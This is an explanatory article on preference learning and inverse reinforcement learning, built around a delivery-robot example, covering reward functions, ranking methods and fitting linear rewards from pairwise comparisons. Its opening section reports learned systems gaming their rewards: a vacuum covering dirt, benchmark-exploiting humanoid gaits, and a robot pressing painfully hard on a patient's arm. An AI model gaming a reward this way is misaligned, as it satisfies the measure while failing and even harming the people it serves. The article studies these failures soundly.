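# Preference learning: inferring a reward function from pairwise comparisons, and how it generalises inverse reinforcement learning

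## Rewards, preferences and demonstrations: the basic terms

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses pairs of items, each marked with the item somebody prefers, to learn a function that gives preferred items higher scores. When the items are courses of behaviour, such as the routes a robot might drive, the function is called a reward function. Engineers who want a machine to behave well usually need a reward function and find it hard to write by hand, so they infer it from what people prefer or from demonstrations, which show what people do. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

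In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to supply a reward function. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why this is difficult. First, a machine may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define the goal, and balancing the two is hard. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in cancer treatment, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which standard algorithms cannot handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to specify how much of one is worth giving up for another,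 which nobody may be able to say.

Language models have taken over part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as computer code, a learning algorithm trains a robot controller on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. Such rewards typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, but a good benchmark score can hide bad behaviour. Of 67 controllers that learned to move a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward rather than in the learning process. In another task, a simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over three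 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but failures such as hopping backwards are easy to recognise.

A careful description in words does not reliably solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write reward functions for three simulated domains: pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the model often wrote a function no better aligned with that reward than the one it wrote with no description.

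### Behaviour as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of step-by-step behaviour is the Markov decision process (MDP). The definitions here follow Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, with some letters changed. An MDP has six parts:

(S, A, P, μ₀, R, γ).

S is the set of states, where each state s describes the situation at one moment. A is the set of actions, where each action a is something the agent (the robot or program that acts) can do in a state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that P depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. R and γ concern reward.

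A trajectory is one course of behaviour, written as a sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …).

People who compare behaviour often look at short clips, so the word will also cover a fragment of a longer sequence. The reward function gives a number to each step of the trajectory:

R(s, a, s′).

Some works let the reward depend on s and a only, which makes little difference for present purposes. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

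G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which is finite as long as every trajectory ends.

Reinforcement learning maximises the return rather than each individual reward, and experienced designers overlook this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts and found that they typically judge how good each state–action pair is by itself, which leads them to misstate the task. Suppose an engineer gives a robot one point for every metre it drives towards a customer's door and nothing for driving away. Each reward looks sensible, but a robot that drives up and down the corridor for long enough earns a higher return than one that drives to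 the door and stops.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s).

Its quality is the return it produces on average, over the starting states, the chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices:

J(π) = E[ G(τ) | π ].

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure:

π* ∈ arg max_π J(π).

Two further functions describe how much return is still attainable. The optimal state value V* is the highest expected return from a given state onwards:

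V*(s) = max_π E[ G(τ) | s₀ = s, π ].

The optimal action value Q* is the highest expected return after a given first action in that state:

Q*(s, a) = max_π E[ G(τ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ].

V* and Q* determine each other. V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s, a) over all actions a, and Q*(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′), the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V* and Q* are unique even when there are many optimal policies. Q* is especially convenient because an agent can behave optimally without further planning by taking an action with the highest Q* in every state.

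### The delivery robot

A small example will do for most of what follows. A delivery robot can take one of four routes, A, B, C or D. Two features describe a route: the number of parcels it delivers and the number of metres it drives on the carpet, which its owner would like to keep clean. The letter φ stands for this pair of numbers. The true reward of a route is a weighted sum of the features,

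w·φ = w₁ × (parcels) + w₂ × (metres on carpet),

with weights w = (3, −2). A delivered parcel is worth three points, and a metre on the carpet costs two.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Metres on carpet | Reward w·φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Route D delivers the most parcels but comes second, because compared with A it gains three points for the extra parcel and loses four for the two metres of carpet.

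The example fits the definitions above if choosing a route counts as a single action in a single starting state. Then Q* is 3 for A, 2 for D, 1 for B and 0 for C, V* of the starting state is 3, and the optimal policy picks A. A route can also consist of several steps, each with its own features. With γ = 1, the return of the whole route is then w times the sum of the features over its steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues represent trajectories in this form. In their lockdown example, the features might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and the hospital capacity, and the weights determine how to trade one against another.

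The learning program receives the features of every route but not the weights w, which it has to infer from what the owner prefers or does. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set up the problem in the same way and point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters. Weights of (6, −4), for example, double every reward in the table but leave the order of the routes unchanged.

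The weighted sum is an assumption about the owner, and it can be false. If she also minds the noise the robot makes at night, no choice of w₁ and w₂ will capture that, because noise is not among the features. A linear reward can still represent many complicated preferences, because the designer can build the complications into the features. For example, an owner who objects to any contact with the carpet, however brief, needs a third feature that is 1 when the robot touches the carpet and 0 otherwise. Finding good features is a large part of the work in practice, and both of these 2026 papers devote a stage of their methods to it. In the robot example, the features are given.

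### Preference relations

The owner's likes and dislikes form a preference relation on the set of routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations: they belong to somebody, and they rank one item against another without calling either of them good. The most economical starting point is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that x is at least as good as y in the person's eyes. Any two items x and y then stand in one of these relations:

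- x ≻ y, strict preference for x: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. (Strict preference for y is the reverse.)
- x ∼ y, indifference: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.
- Incomparability: neither holds.

Indifference is easy to confuse with incomparability. A person who finds two routes equally good has told the learner that their returns are equal. But someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, the encyclopedia's example, has not placed the two losses on a common scale. Wirth and colleagues define indifference as the absence of strict preference in either direction, which merges the two cases, though they discuss incomparable trajectories separately.

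A relation ≽ is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z, and complete if x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair of items x and y. A strict partial order is a transitive relation ≻ in which nothing is preferred to itself; it may leave some pairs unranked. A strict total order also ranks every pair of different items. A total preorder is a complete and transitive relation ≽, and it allows ties.

The robot shows how a partial order becomes a total one. Without the weights, all one can say is that more parcels are better and less carpet is better. That is enough to place A above B, which delivers the same parcel at the cost of a metre of carpet, and A above C, which delivers nothing. The other four pairs remain incomparable, because in each of them one route delivers more parcels and the other spares the carpet. The weights settle all four, and the result is the total order

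A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C.

A utility function u represents a preference relation if u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y, and equal numbers stand for indifference. Only a complete and transitive relation has such a representation. For a finite set, these two conditions are also sufficient, because u can assign each item the number of items to which it is weakly preferred, including itself. For the robot, this gives 4 for A, 3 for D, 2 for B and 1 for C. The numbers 100, 7, 1 and 0 would represent the same order, since an order contains no information about how much better one item is than another. A linear reward w·φ allows fewer choices of numbers. Route D's feature values are exactly twice B's, so D's reward must be twice B's, and no weights produce the values 7 and 1.

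Describing a person's preferences by returns therefore assumes that they are complete and transitive. Real preferences can be incomplete or intransitive. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because of its red ball, box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball, and finds the other balls equally attractive in each comparison. She has a clear preference in every pair, but no three numbers can represent her preferences, since the first would have to exceed the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Indifference can also be intransitive. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, neighbouring cups taste the same and so seem equally good, but the first and last plainly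 differ.

Many economists and philosophers regard transitivity as a condition of rationality. Their best-known argument is that a collector with cyclic preferences over three stamps would keep paying a dealer ten cents to swap one stamp for the next, forever. This argument is about how people should prefer, but a learning program has to work with the preferences people actually report.

### Two ways to infer a reward

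Both inference problems start from an MDP whose reward function is missing. They differ in the data.

In preference learning from behaviour, the data are comparisons. Given N pairs of trajectories with τᵢ ≻ τᵢ′ in each pair, the task is to find a reward function R under which

G(τᵢ) > G(τᵢ′) for i = 1, …, N,

or for as many of the pairs as possible if the person sometimes errs or contradicts herself. The robot's owner might look at routes A and D and choose A, then look at B and C and choose B.

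In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are demonstrations. Given trajectories τ₁, …, τₘ from someone who is presumably pursuing her own reward, the task is to find a reward function R under which this behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Here, the owner drives the robot along route A by remote control, without mentioning B, C or D.

The two problems also differ in what people have to do. A demonstrator produces the trajectories herself and must be good enough at the task for her behaviour to show what she is trying to achieve. In preference-based learning, the algorithm usually produces the trajectories and the person only judges them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider such judgements much easier to give than demonstrations. They add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a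 machine. For example, a passenger may well want a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than she does.

Demonstrations contain no explicit comparisons, but one can derive comparisons from them by adding the assumption, stated by Wirth and colleagues, that a demonstrated trajectory is preferred to all others. A single drive along route A then implies A ≻ B, A ≻ C and A ≻ D, but does not determine the order of B, C and D.

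## Preference learning as Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier define it

Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier propose a common terminology for preference learning in their introduction to *Preference Learning* (2010), a book they edited. Their examples come from search engines, online shops and the reviewing of scientific papers. In their general definition, the learner starts with a set of items and some known preferences, and has to find a function that predicts preferences for a new set of items, or for the same items in a different context.

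Preference learning differs from preference elicitation in its emphasis on prediction. In preference elicitation, a program asks one person well-chosen questions to work out her utility function. According to a later tutorial, *Preference Learning* (Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, 2012), preference learning typically involves no such dialogue, has to cope with noisy data and aims above all at accurate predictions. Learning a reward function from comparisons shares features with both. As Wirth and colleagues point out, an algorithm that repeatedly shows the expert new trajectories also has to choose which pairs to ask about.

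### Three ranking tasks

Most of the 2010 introduction is about ranking, where the predicted preferences have to form a total order. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish three tasks by their training data and the prediction they require. The delivery robot can illustrate all of them:

- **Label ranking.** The manufacturer has sold the robot to many households and wants to predict how a new household would order the same four routes. The household is the instance, and the routes are the labels.
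- **Instance ranking.** An owner grades routes as bad, acceptable or good, and the learner has to order new routes so that better grades come first.
- **Object ranking.** An owner compares routes in pairs, and the learner has to order new routes.

| Task | Training data | Function to learn | Error measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ranking | Instances x; a fixed set of labels y₁, …, yₖ; for each instance, comparisons yᵢ ≻ₓ yⱼ | From any instance x to a total order of the k labels | Kendall distance, position error |
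| Instance ranking | Instances x, each with one of k grades y₁ < … < yₖ | From any set of new instances to a total order of them | AUC for two grades, C-index for more |
| Object ranking | Objects z from a possibly infinite set Z; a finite number of comparisons zᵢ ≻ zⱼ | From any set of objects to a total order of them | Kendall distance, precision, recall, NDCG |

The subscript in yᵢ ≻ₓ yⱼ means that the preference belongs to instance x, so another household may prefer yⱼ. In an earlier two-page article, also titled *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier described only label and object preferences, the two cases in which the data are comparisons. In instance ranking, the data are grades instead.

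The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that the predicted order reverses. Suppose a household's true order of routes is A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C. The predictions C ≻ A ≻ D ≻ B and A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D each reverse three of the six pairs, so they have the same Kendall distance, but only the second puts the best route, A, first. The position error counts the routes predicted ahead of A, so it is one for the first prediction and zero for the second.

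In instance ranking with two grades, the AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the share of good–bad pairs in which the good item ranks higher. Another tutorial, *Preference Learning* (Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, 2010), gives the example of a ranking with a bad item at the top, then two good ones, then two more bad ones. Two of the six good–bad pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 4/6. The C-index extends the same count to more than two grades.

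Object rankings are often long, and people look mainly at the top. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) therefore divides the relevance of the item in position i by log(i + 1), adds up the results and divides the total by the highest total possible. If two of four web pages are relevant, a ranking that puts them first and third scores 0.92, while one that puts them third and fourth scores 0.57. The top matters even more for a learned reward function, because a robot that maximises it will carry out only the trajectory with the highest score.

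### Choices as comparisons

Many data sets contain no comparisons but allow the learner to derive some. In ordinary classification, each training example x has one correct label yᵢ. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier read this as the set of preferences

{ yᵢ ≻ₓ yⱼ : j ≠ i },

meaning that the correct label beats every other. If a photograph has the label "cat", and the alternatives are "dog", "horse" and "bird", the label yields three comparisons. The order of dog, horse and bird remains open. In general, one label yields k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons. If an example has several correct labels, each of them beats each of the incorrect ones. A label ranker can learn from these comparisons and then act as a classifier by returning only its top label.

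We can infer preferences from people's choices in the same way. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) gives the example of a user who opens the third email in a list first. This suggests that the email should have come before the others, though it doesn't show that the email is urgent, or how urgent it is. Search engines can use clicks similarly, by assuming that a user prefers the page she clicked on to nearby pages she skipped.

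The restriction to nearby pages matters because a choice is evidence only about alternatives the person considered, and most people never look past the first ten results. In classification, the alternatives are a short, fixed list. Like a class label, a demonstrated drive along route A marks one option as preferred to the alternatives, but these are all the other trajectories the robot could have followed.

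### Learning a utility function

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe two main techniques, either of which can serve for all three tasks. The first is to learn a utility function and sort the items by their utilities. If the training data included the utilities, this would be ordinary regression. In object and label ranking, the learner knows only that one item should score higher than another, so each comparison becomes a constraint on the unknown function. With the robot's linear reward w·φ, for example, the answer A ≻ D means that

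w₁ > 2w₁ + 2w₂, or equivalently w₁ < −2w₂.

The owner values a parcel less than two metres of clean carpet. The learner then looks for a function that satisfies the constraints as far as possible.

In label ranking, the utility of a label y depends on the instance x, so the utility function is f(x, y). Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier point out that treating the pair (x, y) as a single object turns label ranking into object ranking. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is a function of this kind, with the state as the instance and the action as the label.

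Gerald Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989), first formalised the idea of learning a utility function from compared objects. He wanted a neural network to choose backgammon moves as an expert would, from about twenty legal moves in a typical position. Scoring every move by hand would have taken too long, and experts do not think in scores. Tesauro recorded the move the expert chose and trained the network on pairs of positions, treating the one that resulted from the expert's move as better than one that resulted from another legal move.

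His network has two matching halves, each of which maps one of the two positions to a number. The output depends only on the difference between these numbers, so swapping the positions exactly reverses the preference. The preferences also cannot form a cycle, because they follow the order of the numbers. After training, either half is a utility function that evaluates single positions.

The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest category of test positions, the network chose his move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a network trained on numerical scores. Against Gammontool, a commercial program, a system built from the new networks won 64% of its games, up from 59% with the older ones. The two kinds of network encoded the board differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training method. However, the older networks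 had the more elaborate, hand-crafted encoding, and the older network for the hardest category had 8,000 adjustable weights, compared with 300 in the new one.

Tesauro's data were effectively demonstrations. The expert played, and the comparisons came from assuming that his move was better than every legal alternative. The network learned to evaluate positions rather than a reward function in the sense of a Markov decision process. An evaluation covers everything that may still happen in the game, so it is more like the state value V*.

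A utility function usually has a restricted form, which can rule out most rankings before the learner sees any data. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier illustrate this with lexicographic orders, which rank items by the most important attribute and use the others only to break ties. Four yes-or-no attributes describe 16 different objects, which have about 2 × 10¹³ possible rankings, but only 384 of these are lexicographic. A learner that assumes a lexicographic order needs far less data if the assumption is right, but no amount of data will lead it to the correct ranking if the assumption is wrong. The robot's linear reward is restricted in the same way. C always scores zero and D always scores twice as much as B, so B has to lie between C and D, which leaves 8 of the 24 strict orders of the four routes.

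### Learning the preference relation

The other technique is to learn a function of two items that predicts which one the person prefers. This makes training simpler, because each comparison is already an example of the desired output. Prediction is harder, because the function's outputs for different pairs may not be transitive, in which case they do not determine a ranking.

Cohen and colleagues use this technique for object ranking, in two stages. They first learn a function PREF(u, v) with values between 0 and 1, where 1 is a strong recommendation to rank u above v, 0 is the opposite and ½ is an abstention. Their application is web search, with several search strategies that each rank pages in their own way. PREF is a weighted average of these rankings:

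PREF(u, v) = w₁R₁(u, v) + … + w_N R_N(u, v).

Rᵢ(u, v) is 1 if strategy i ranks u above v, 0 if it ranks u below v, and ½ if it does neither. After each search, the user supplies some comparisons, which may contradict one another. The algorithm multiplies each strategy's weight by β^loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is the strategy's average disagreement with the user's comparisons. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and β is 0.5. If one contradicts 20% of the user's comparisons and the other 60%, their new weights are 57% and 43%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for β = 0.5, the total loss of PREF is at most 2 ln N plus 1.39 times the total loss of the best single strategy, where N is the number of strategies.

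PREF can be cyclic even if every strategy is consistent. Suppose three equally weighted strategies rank three pages in the orders p, q, r; q, r, p; and r, p, q. Two of the three strategies then put p above q, two put q above r, and two put r above p.

The second stage therefore has to find a total order that agrees with PREF as closely as possible, where agreement is the sum of PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which u ranks above v. Trying every order quickly becomes infeasible, since ten items have 3.6 million orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. The problem remains NP-complete even if each strategy only sorts the items into three levels. They also give simple greedy algorithms guaranteed to find a good approximation. Fürnkranz and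 Hüllermeier note that many other natural measures of agreement also lead to NP-hard problems, but that simple voting often works well.

Their own method for label ranking, ranking by pairwise comparison, relies on such voting. It trains a separate model for each pair of labels, which makes k(k − 1)/2 models for k labels. Given a new instance x, the model for yᵢ and yⱼ outputs a number fᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which counts as a partial vote for yᵢ, and the remainder, fⱼᵢ = 1 − fᵢⱼ, goes to yⱼ. The method then ranks the labels by their total votes, a generalisation of the Borda count from the theory of elections. For a household choosing among the robot's four routes, the six models might give these votes:

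| Votes for | against A | against B | against C | against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 1.5 |

B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B, so the predictions contain a cycle. The vote totals give the order A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C. This order contradicts only the prediction that C beats D, the least confident of the three in the cycle.

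### Where reward learning belongs

In this scheme, learning a reward function from compared trajectories is object ranking with a utility function. The trajectories are the objects, and the return G is their utility. Unlike in object ranking generally, the utility of a trajectory has to be a sum of rewards for its steps, and the learner will use that utility to find new behaviour as well as to sort existing trajectories.

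The second feature gives utility functions an advantage over preference relations, because standard reinforcement learning maximises an average and therefore needs numbers. For the same reason, a correct ranking may not be enough. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 for routes A, D, B and C produce the same order as 100, 7, 1 and 0. But suppose the robot can either take route D for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal probability. Route D has the higher average reward under the first set (2 against 1.5), but the gamble does under the second (50 against 7). None of the error measures for object ranking would distinguish the two sets.

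The 2010 introduction is about ranking and covers neither reinforcement learning nor inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers, including Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, connected preference learning to these fields in later work.

### Preferences in sequential decisions

Two years later, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, extended the scheme to step-by-step behaviour. One of their motivating examples is annotated chess games, in which commentators rate positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and moves from blunder to excellent. If positions are states and moves are actions, the position ratings help to rank states (object ranking), and the move ratings help to rank the actions available in a state (label ranking). Neither kind of rating can replace the other, because an excellent move may only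 save a player from immediate defeat, and a bad move may miss a checkmate but still leave a good position.

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from a preference relation on trajectories, in which some pairs may be incomparable. Each policy can produce many trajectories with different probabilities. Without numerical returns, they can't compare policies by average return, so they use a form of stochastic dominance. Roughly, policy π is at least as good as policy π′ if, for every trajectory τ, π is at least as likely as π′ to produce a trajectory at least as good as τ.

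When the weights are unknown, the robot's routes are only partially ordered. A policy that takes route A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 is better than one that takes each with probability 0.5. But routes A and D are incomparable, so a policy that always takes A is incomparable with one that always takes D. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy is better, so there can be many optimal policies that are incomparable with one another. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there.

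Their algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, learns to rank actions. It needs a simulator and works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, simulate several trajectories for each action. Each trajectory begins with that action and then follows the current policy.
3. For each pair of actions a and a′, record a ≻ₛ a′ if the trajectories that begin with a are significantly better than those that begin with a′.
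4. Train a label ranker on all the recorded comparisons. The new policy takes the action that the label ranker puts first in each state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops improving or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

Fürnkranz and colleagues used ranking by pairwise comparison in step 4. They advise against it for problems with very many actions, because the number of models grows with the square of the number of actions, which makes them hard to store.

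They first tested the algorithm on two standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They compared three methods. The first trained a classifier to predict the best action in each state. The second trained a label ranker, but only on comparisons between the best action and the others. The third was the full algorithm, which uses every clear comparison, including those between two poor actions. They ran 750 trials of each method on each version of the two problems, with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, the best success rates of the first two methods fell, while the full algorithm's stayed about the same.

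The amount of usable data explains much of the gap. The first two methods can learn from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. With nine actions, this was true of 27% of the states in the pole problem and 15% in the car problem. The full algorithm needs only one pair of actions that clearly differ, so it could use 78% of the states in the pole problem and 54% in the car problem. In the pole problem, it obtained 54% of all possible comparisons, while the second method obtained about 6%.

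The second method in this experiment uses the kind of data that a demonstration provides, one action that beats the rest, so the experiment bears on how demonstrations relate to comparisons. With nine actions, comparisons involving the best action would make up only two ninths of the total, even if every state had a clear winner. However, the experiment exaggerates the disadvantage of demonstrations, because the second method lost most of its data by discarding states without a clear winner, whereas a human demonstrator acts in every state she visits. The program derived its comparisons from simulated returns rather than from people, so the results show how useful the extra comparisons are but not how reliably people could supply them.

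The other experiment used preferences that do not come from a numerical reward. It simulated six months of chemotherapy, with one of four dose levels each month. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. An earlier study had treated the same model as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced these numbers with a partial order. A treatment the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. When the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both no greater. All other pairs of treatments are incomparable.

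The algorithm learned a policy from 1,000 simulated patients, and the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. No random mixture of the four constant doses could achieve both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than the policy. The policy also had a significantly lower death rate than any constant dose or a randomly chosen one. These are weak baselines, and the researchers did not compare the policy with the one from the earlier study, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can learn a workable policy without the −60, but not that it learns a better one.

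The framework also has no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning uses to pass information between states by linking each state's value to the values of the states that follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open under what conditions preferences between single actions lead to a policy that is optimal overall. Learning a reward function avoids both problems because standard algorithms can then find a policy, but this assumes that numbers can represent the preferences.

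Fürnkranz and colleagues briefly compare their approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which they describe as having a similar goal but stronger assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs observations of a presumably optimal policy, while their approach needs only comparisons between actions or trajectories that may all be poor. Their approach also does not have to produce a reward function, as long as it finds a policy that fits the preferences. They name a preference-based formulation of inverse reinforcement learning as a goal for future work. Rothkopf (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already connected inverse reinforcement learning to preferences by treating observed behaviour as evidence about the agent's preferences and calculating a probability distribution over them. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, including Fürnkranz,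 makes the explicit step from demonstrations to pairwise preferences.

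## Finding a reward function that fits known preferences

The simplest version of the problem leaves out human error. Suppose that every comparison is correct. The data are then a finite set of pairs

x₁ ≻ y₁, …, x_N ≻ y_N,

and the learner has to find a function r, within some class of functions, for which

r(xᵢ) > r(yᵢ) for i = 1, …, N.

The items can be web pages, routes or trajectories. For trajectories, r is the return G. Whether a solution exists depends on the comparisons and on the class of functions.

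### When a solution exists

If r can assign any number to each item, a solution exists if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle. A cycle rules out a solution because an item in it would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, one can construct r for a finite set by sorting the items into layers. The top layer contains every item to which nothing is preferred. At least one such item exists, because repeatedly moving from an item to one the person prefers never leads back to an earlier item, so the process must end. The next layer contains every item to which nothing is preferred once the top layer is removed, and so on. Each item's score is the number of its layer, counted from the bottom. If x ≻ y, then y cannot enter a layer until x has been removed, so x scores higher.

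Suppose the robot's owner has said only that D ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C. The layers are {A, D}, {B} and {C}, with scores 2, 1 and 0. A and D tie, although the owner never called them equally good, and A scores higher than B, although she never compared them. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) use the same layers in a proof in *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations*. They call such a function a one-way representation, meaning that a preferred item always scores higher but a higher score does not imply a preference. A utility function in the earlier sense required complete and transitive preferences because it had to match the preference relation in both directions, but a one-way representation does not require either property.

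Wirth and colleagues write that a numerical utility always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable, presumably assuming transitivity. Without that assumption, the cyclic preferences over the three boxes of ornaments are a counterexample. A one-way representation depends on the absence of cycles, and it can exist even when some pairs are incomparable.

The sorting argument requires a finite set. Salonen and Vartiainen give the example of a circle of radius 1 on which each point is worse than the point one unit further clockwise. There is no cycle, because the circumference, 2π, is irrational and steps of one unit never lead back to the start. But every point has a better one, so there is no top layer to remove. Data sets are finite, so this difficulty does not arise in practice.

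An unrestricted r has a more practical weakness, which is that it leaves the score of any new item completely open. To score a new route, the learner needs features and a smaller class of functions. With a linear reward r(x) = w·φ(x), the condition becomes

w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)) > 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Only the difference between the two items' features matters. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer) treats this difference as the pair's feature vector, which turns learning to rank into learning to classify pairs.

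A linear reward function fits fewer sets of comparisons. An owner who answers B ≻ C and B ≻ D has created no cycle, and scoring B as 1 and C and D as 0 fits her answers. But the feature differences are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no w has a positive product with both. According to a classical theorem on linear inequalities, a suitable w exists unless one can multiply the difference vectors by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. A cycle is a special case, since the differences around it add up to zero. Linear programming efficiently finds a suitable w or proves that there is none.

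### Half-spaces and the cone of weights

Each weight vector w is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The vectors that give x and y the same score form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a comparison as cutting the space of possible linear rewards in half along this hyperplane and keeping only the half in which the preferred item scores higher. In the paper's example, a robot moves around a room with a rug, and the three features concern staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. A person compares two trajectories and prefers the one that avoids the rug. Her answer removes the half of the space in which driving on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, because both trajectories reach it.

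After N comparisons, the feasible weights are those that lie in all N half-spaces. They form a cone: if w fits the comparisons, so does every positive multiple of w, and if two vectors fit, so does their sum. Since multiplying the weights by a positive number changes no preference, one can fix the size of one of them. Setting w₂ = −1 for the delivery robot assumes that the owner dislikes carpet driving, and it makes one metre of clean carpet the unit of reward. The other weight, w₁, is then the number of metres that a parcel is worth to her. The true weights (3, −2) correspond to w₁ = 1.5. The rewards of the four routes are

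A: w₁  B: w₁ − 1  C: 0  D: 2w₁ − 2.

The comparison D ≻ B means that 2w₁ − 2 > w₁ − 1, so w₁ must exceed 1. This rules out every owner for whom a parcel is worth one metre of carpet or less. If she then adds B ≻ C and D ≻ C, the conditions w₁ − 1 > 0 and 2w₁ − 2 > 0 also reduce to w₁ > 1. These two comparisons give the learner no new information because the feature differences of all three pairs point in the same direction, with the better route delivering one extra parcel for each extra metre of carpet. The table lists all six comparisons that the true weights imply.

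| Comparison | Difference in features | Condition if w₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | (0, −1) | always true |
| A ≻ C | (1, 0) | w₁ > 0 |
| D ≻ B | (1, 1) | w₁ > 1 |
| B ≻ C | (1, 1) | w₁ > 1 |
| D ≻ C | (2, 2) | w₁ > 1 |
| A ≻ D | (−1, −2) | w₁ < 2 |

D ≻ B and A ≻ D together restrict w₁ to values between 1 and 2, all of which produce the order A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C. Two well-chosen comparisons therefore give the same information as all six. They also make the assumption about the carpet unnecessary, because without a fixed w₂ they require −w₂ < w₁ < −2w₂, which is possible only if w₂ is negative. They narrow the possible directions of w from 360 degrees to a cone about 18 degrees wide.

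### Choosing one reward from the cone

Every w₁ between 1 and 2 fits the owner's answers, but different values can rank new routes differently. A route with four parcels and four metres of carpet would rank above A if w₁ is greater than 4/3 and below A if it is less. The learner therefore needs a rule for picking one reward function, or a way of working with all those that fit.

A common rule is to maximise the margin, which is the smallest gap in score between the two items of any compared pair, relative to the length of the weight vector. Herbrich and colleagues do this by finding the shortest w for which

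w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, N.

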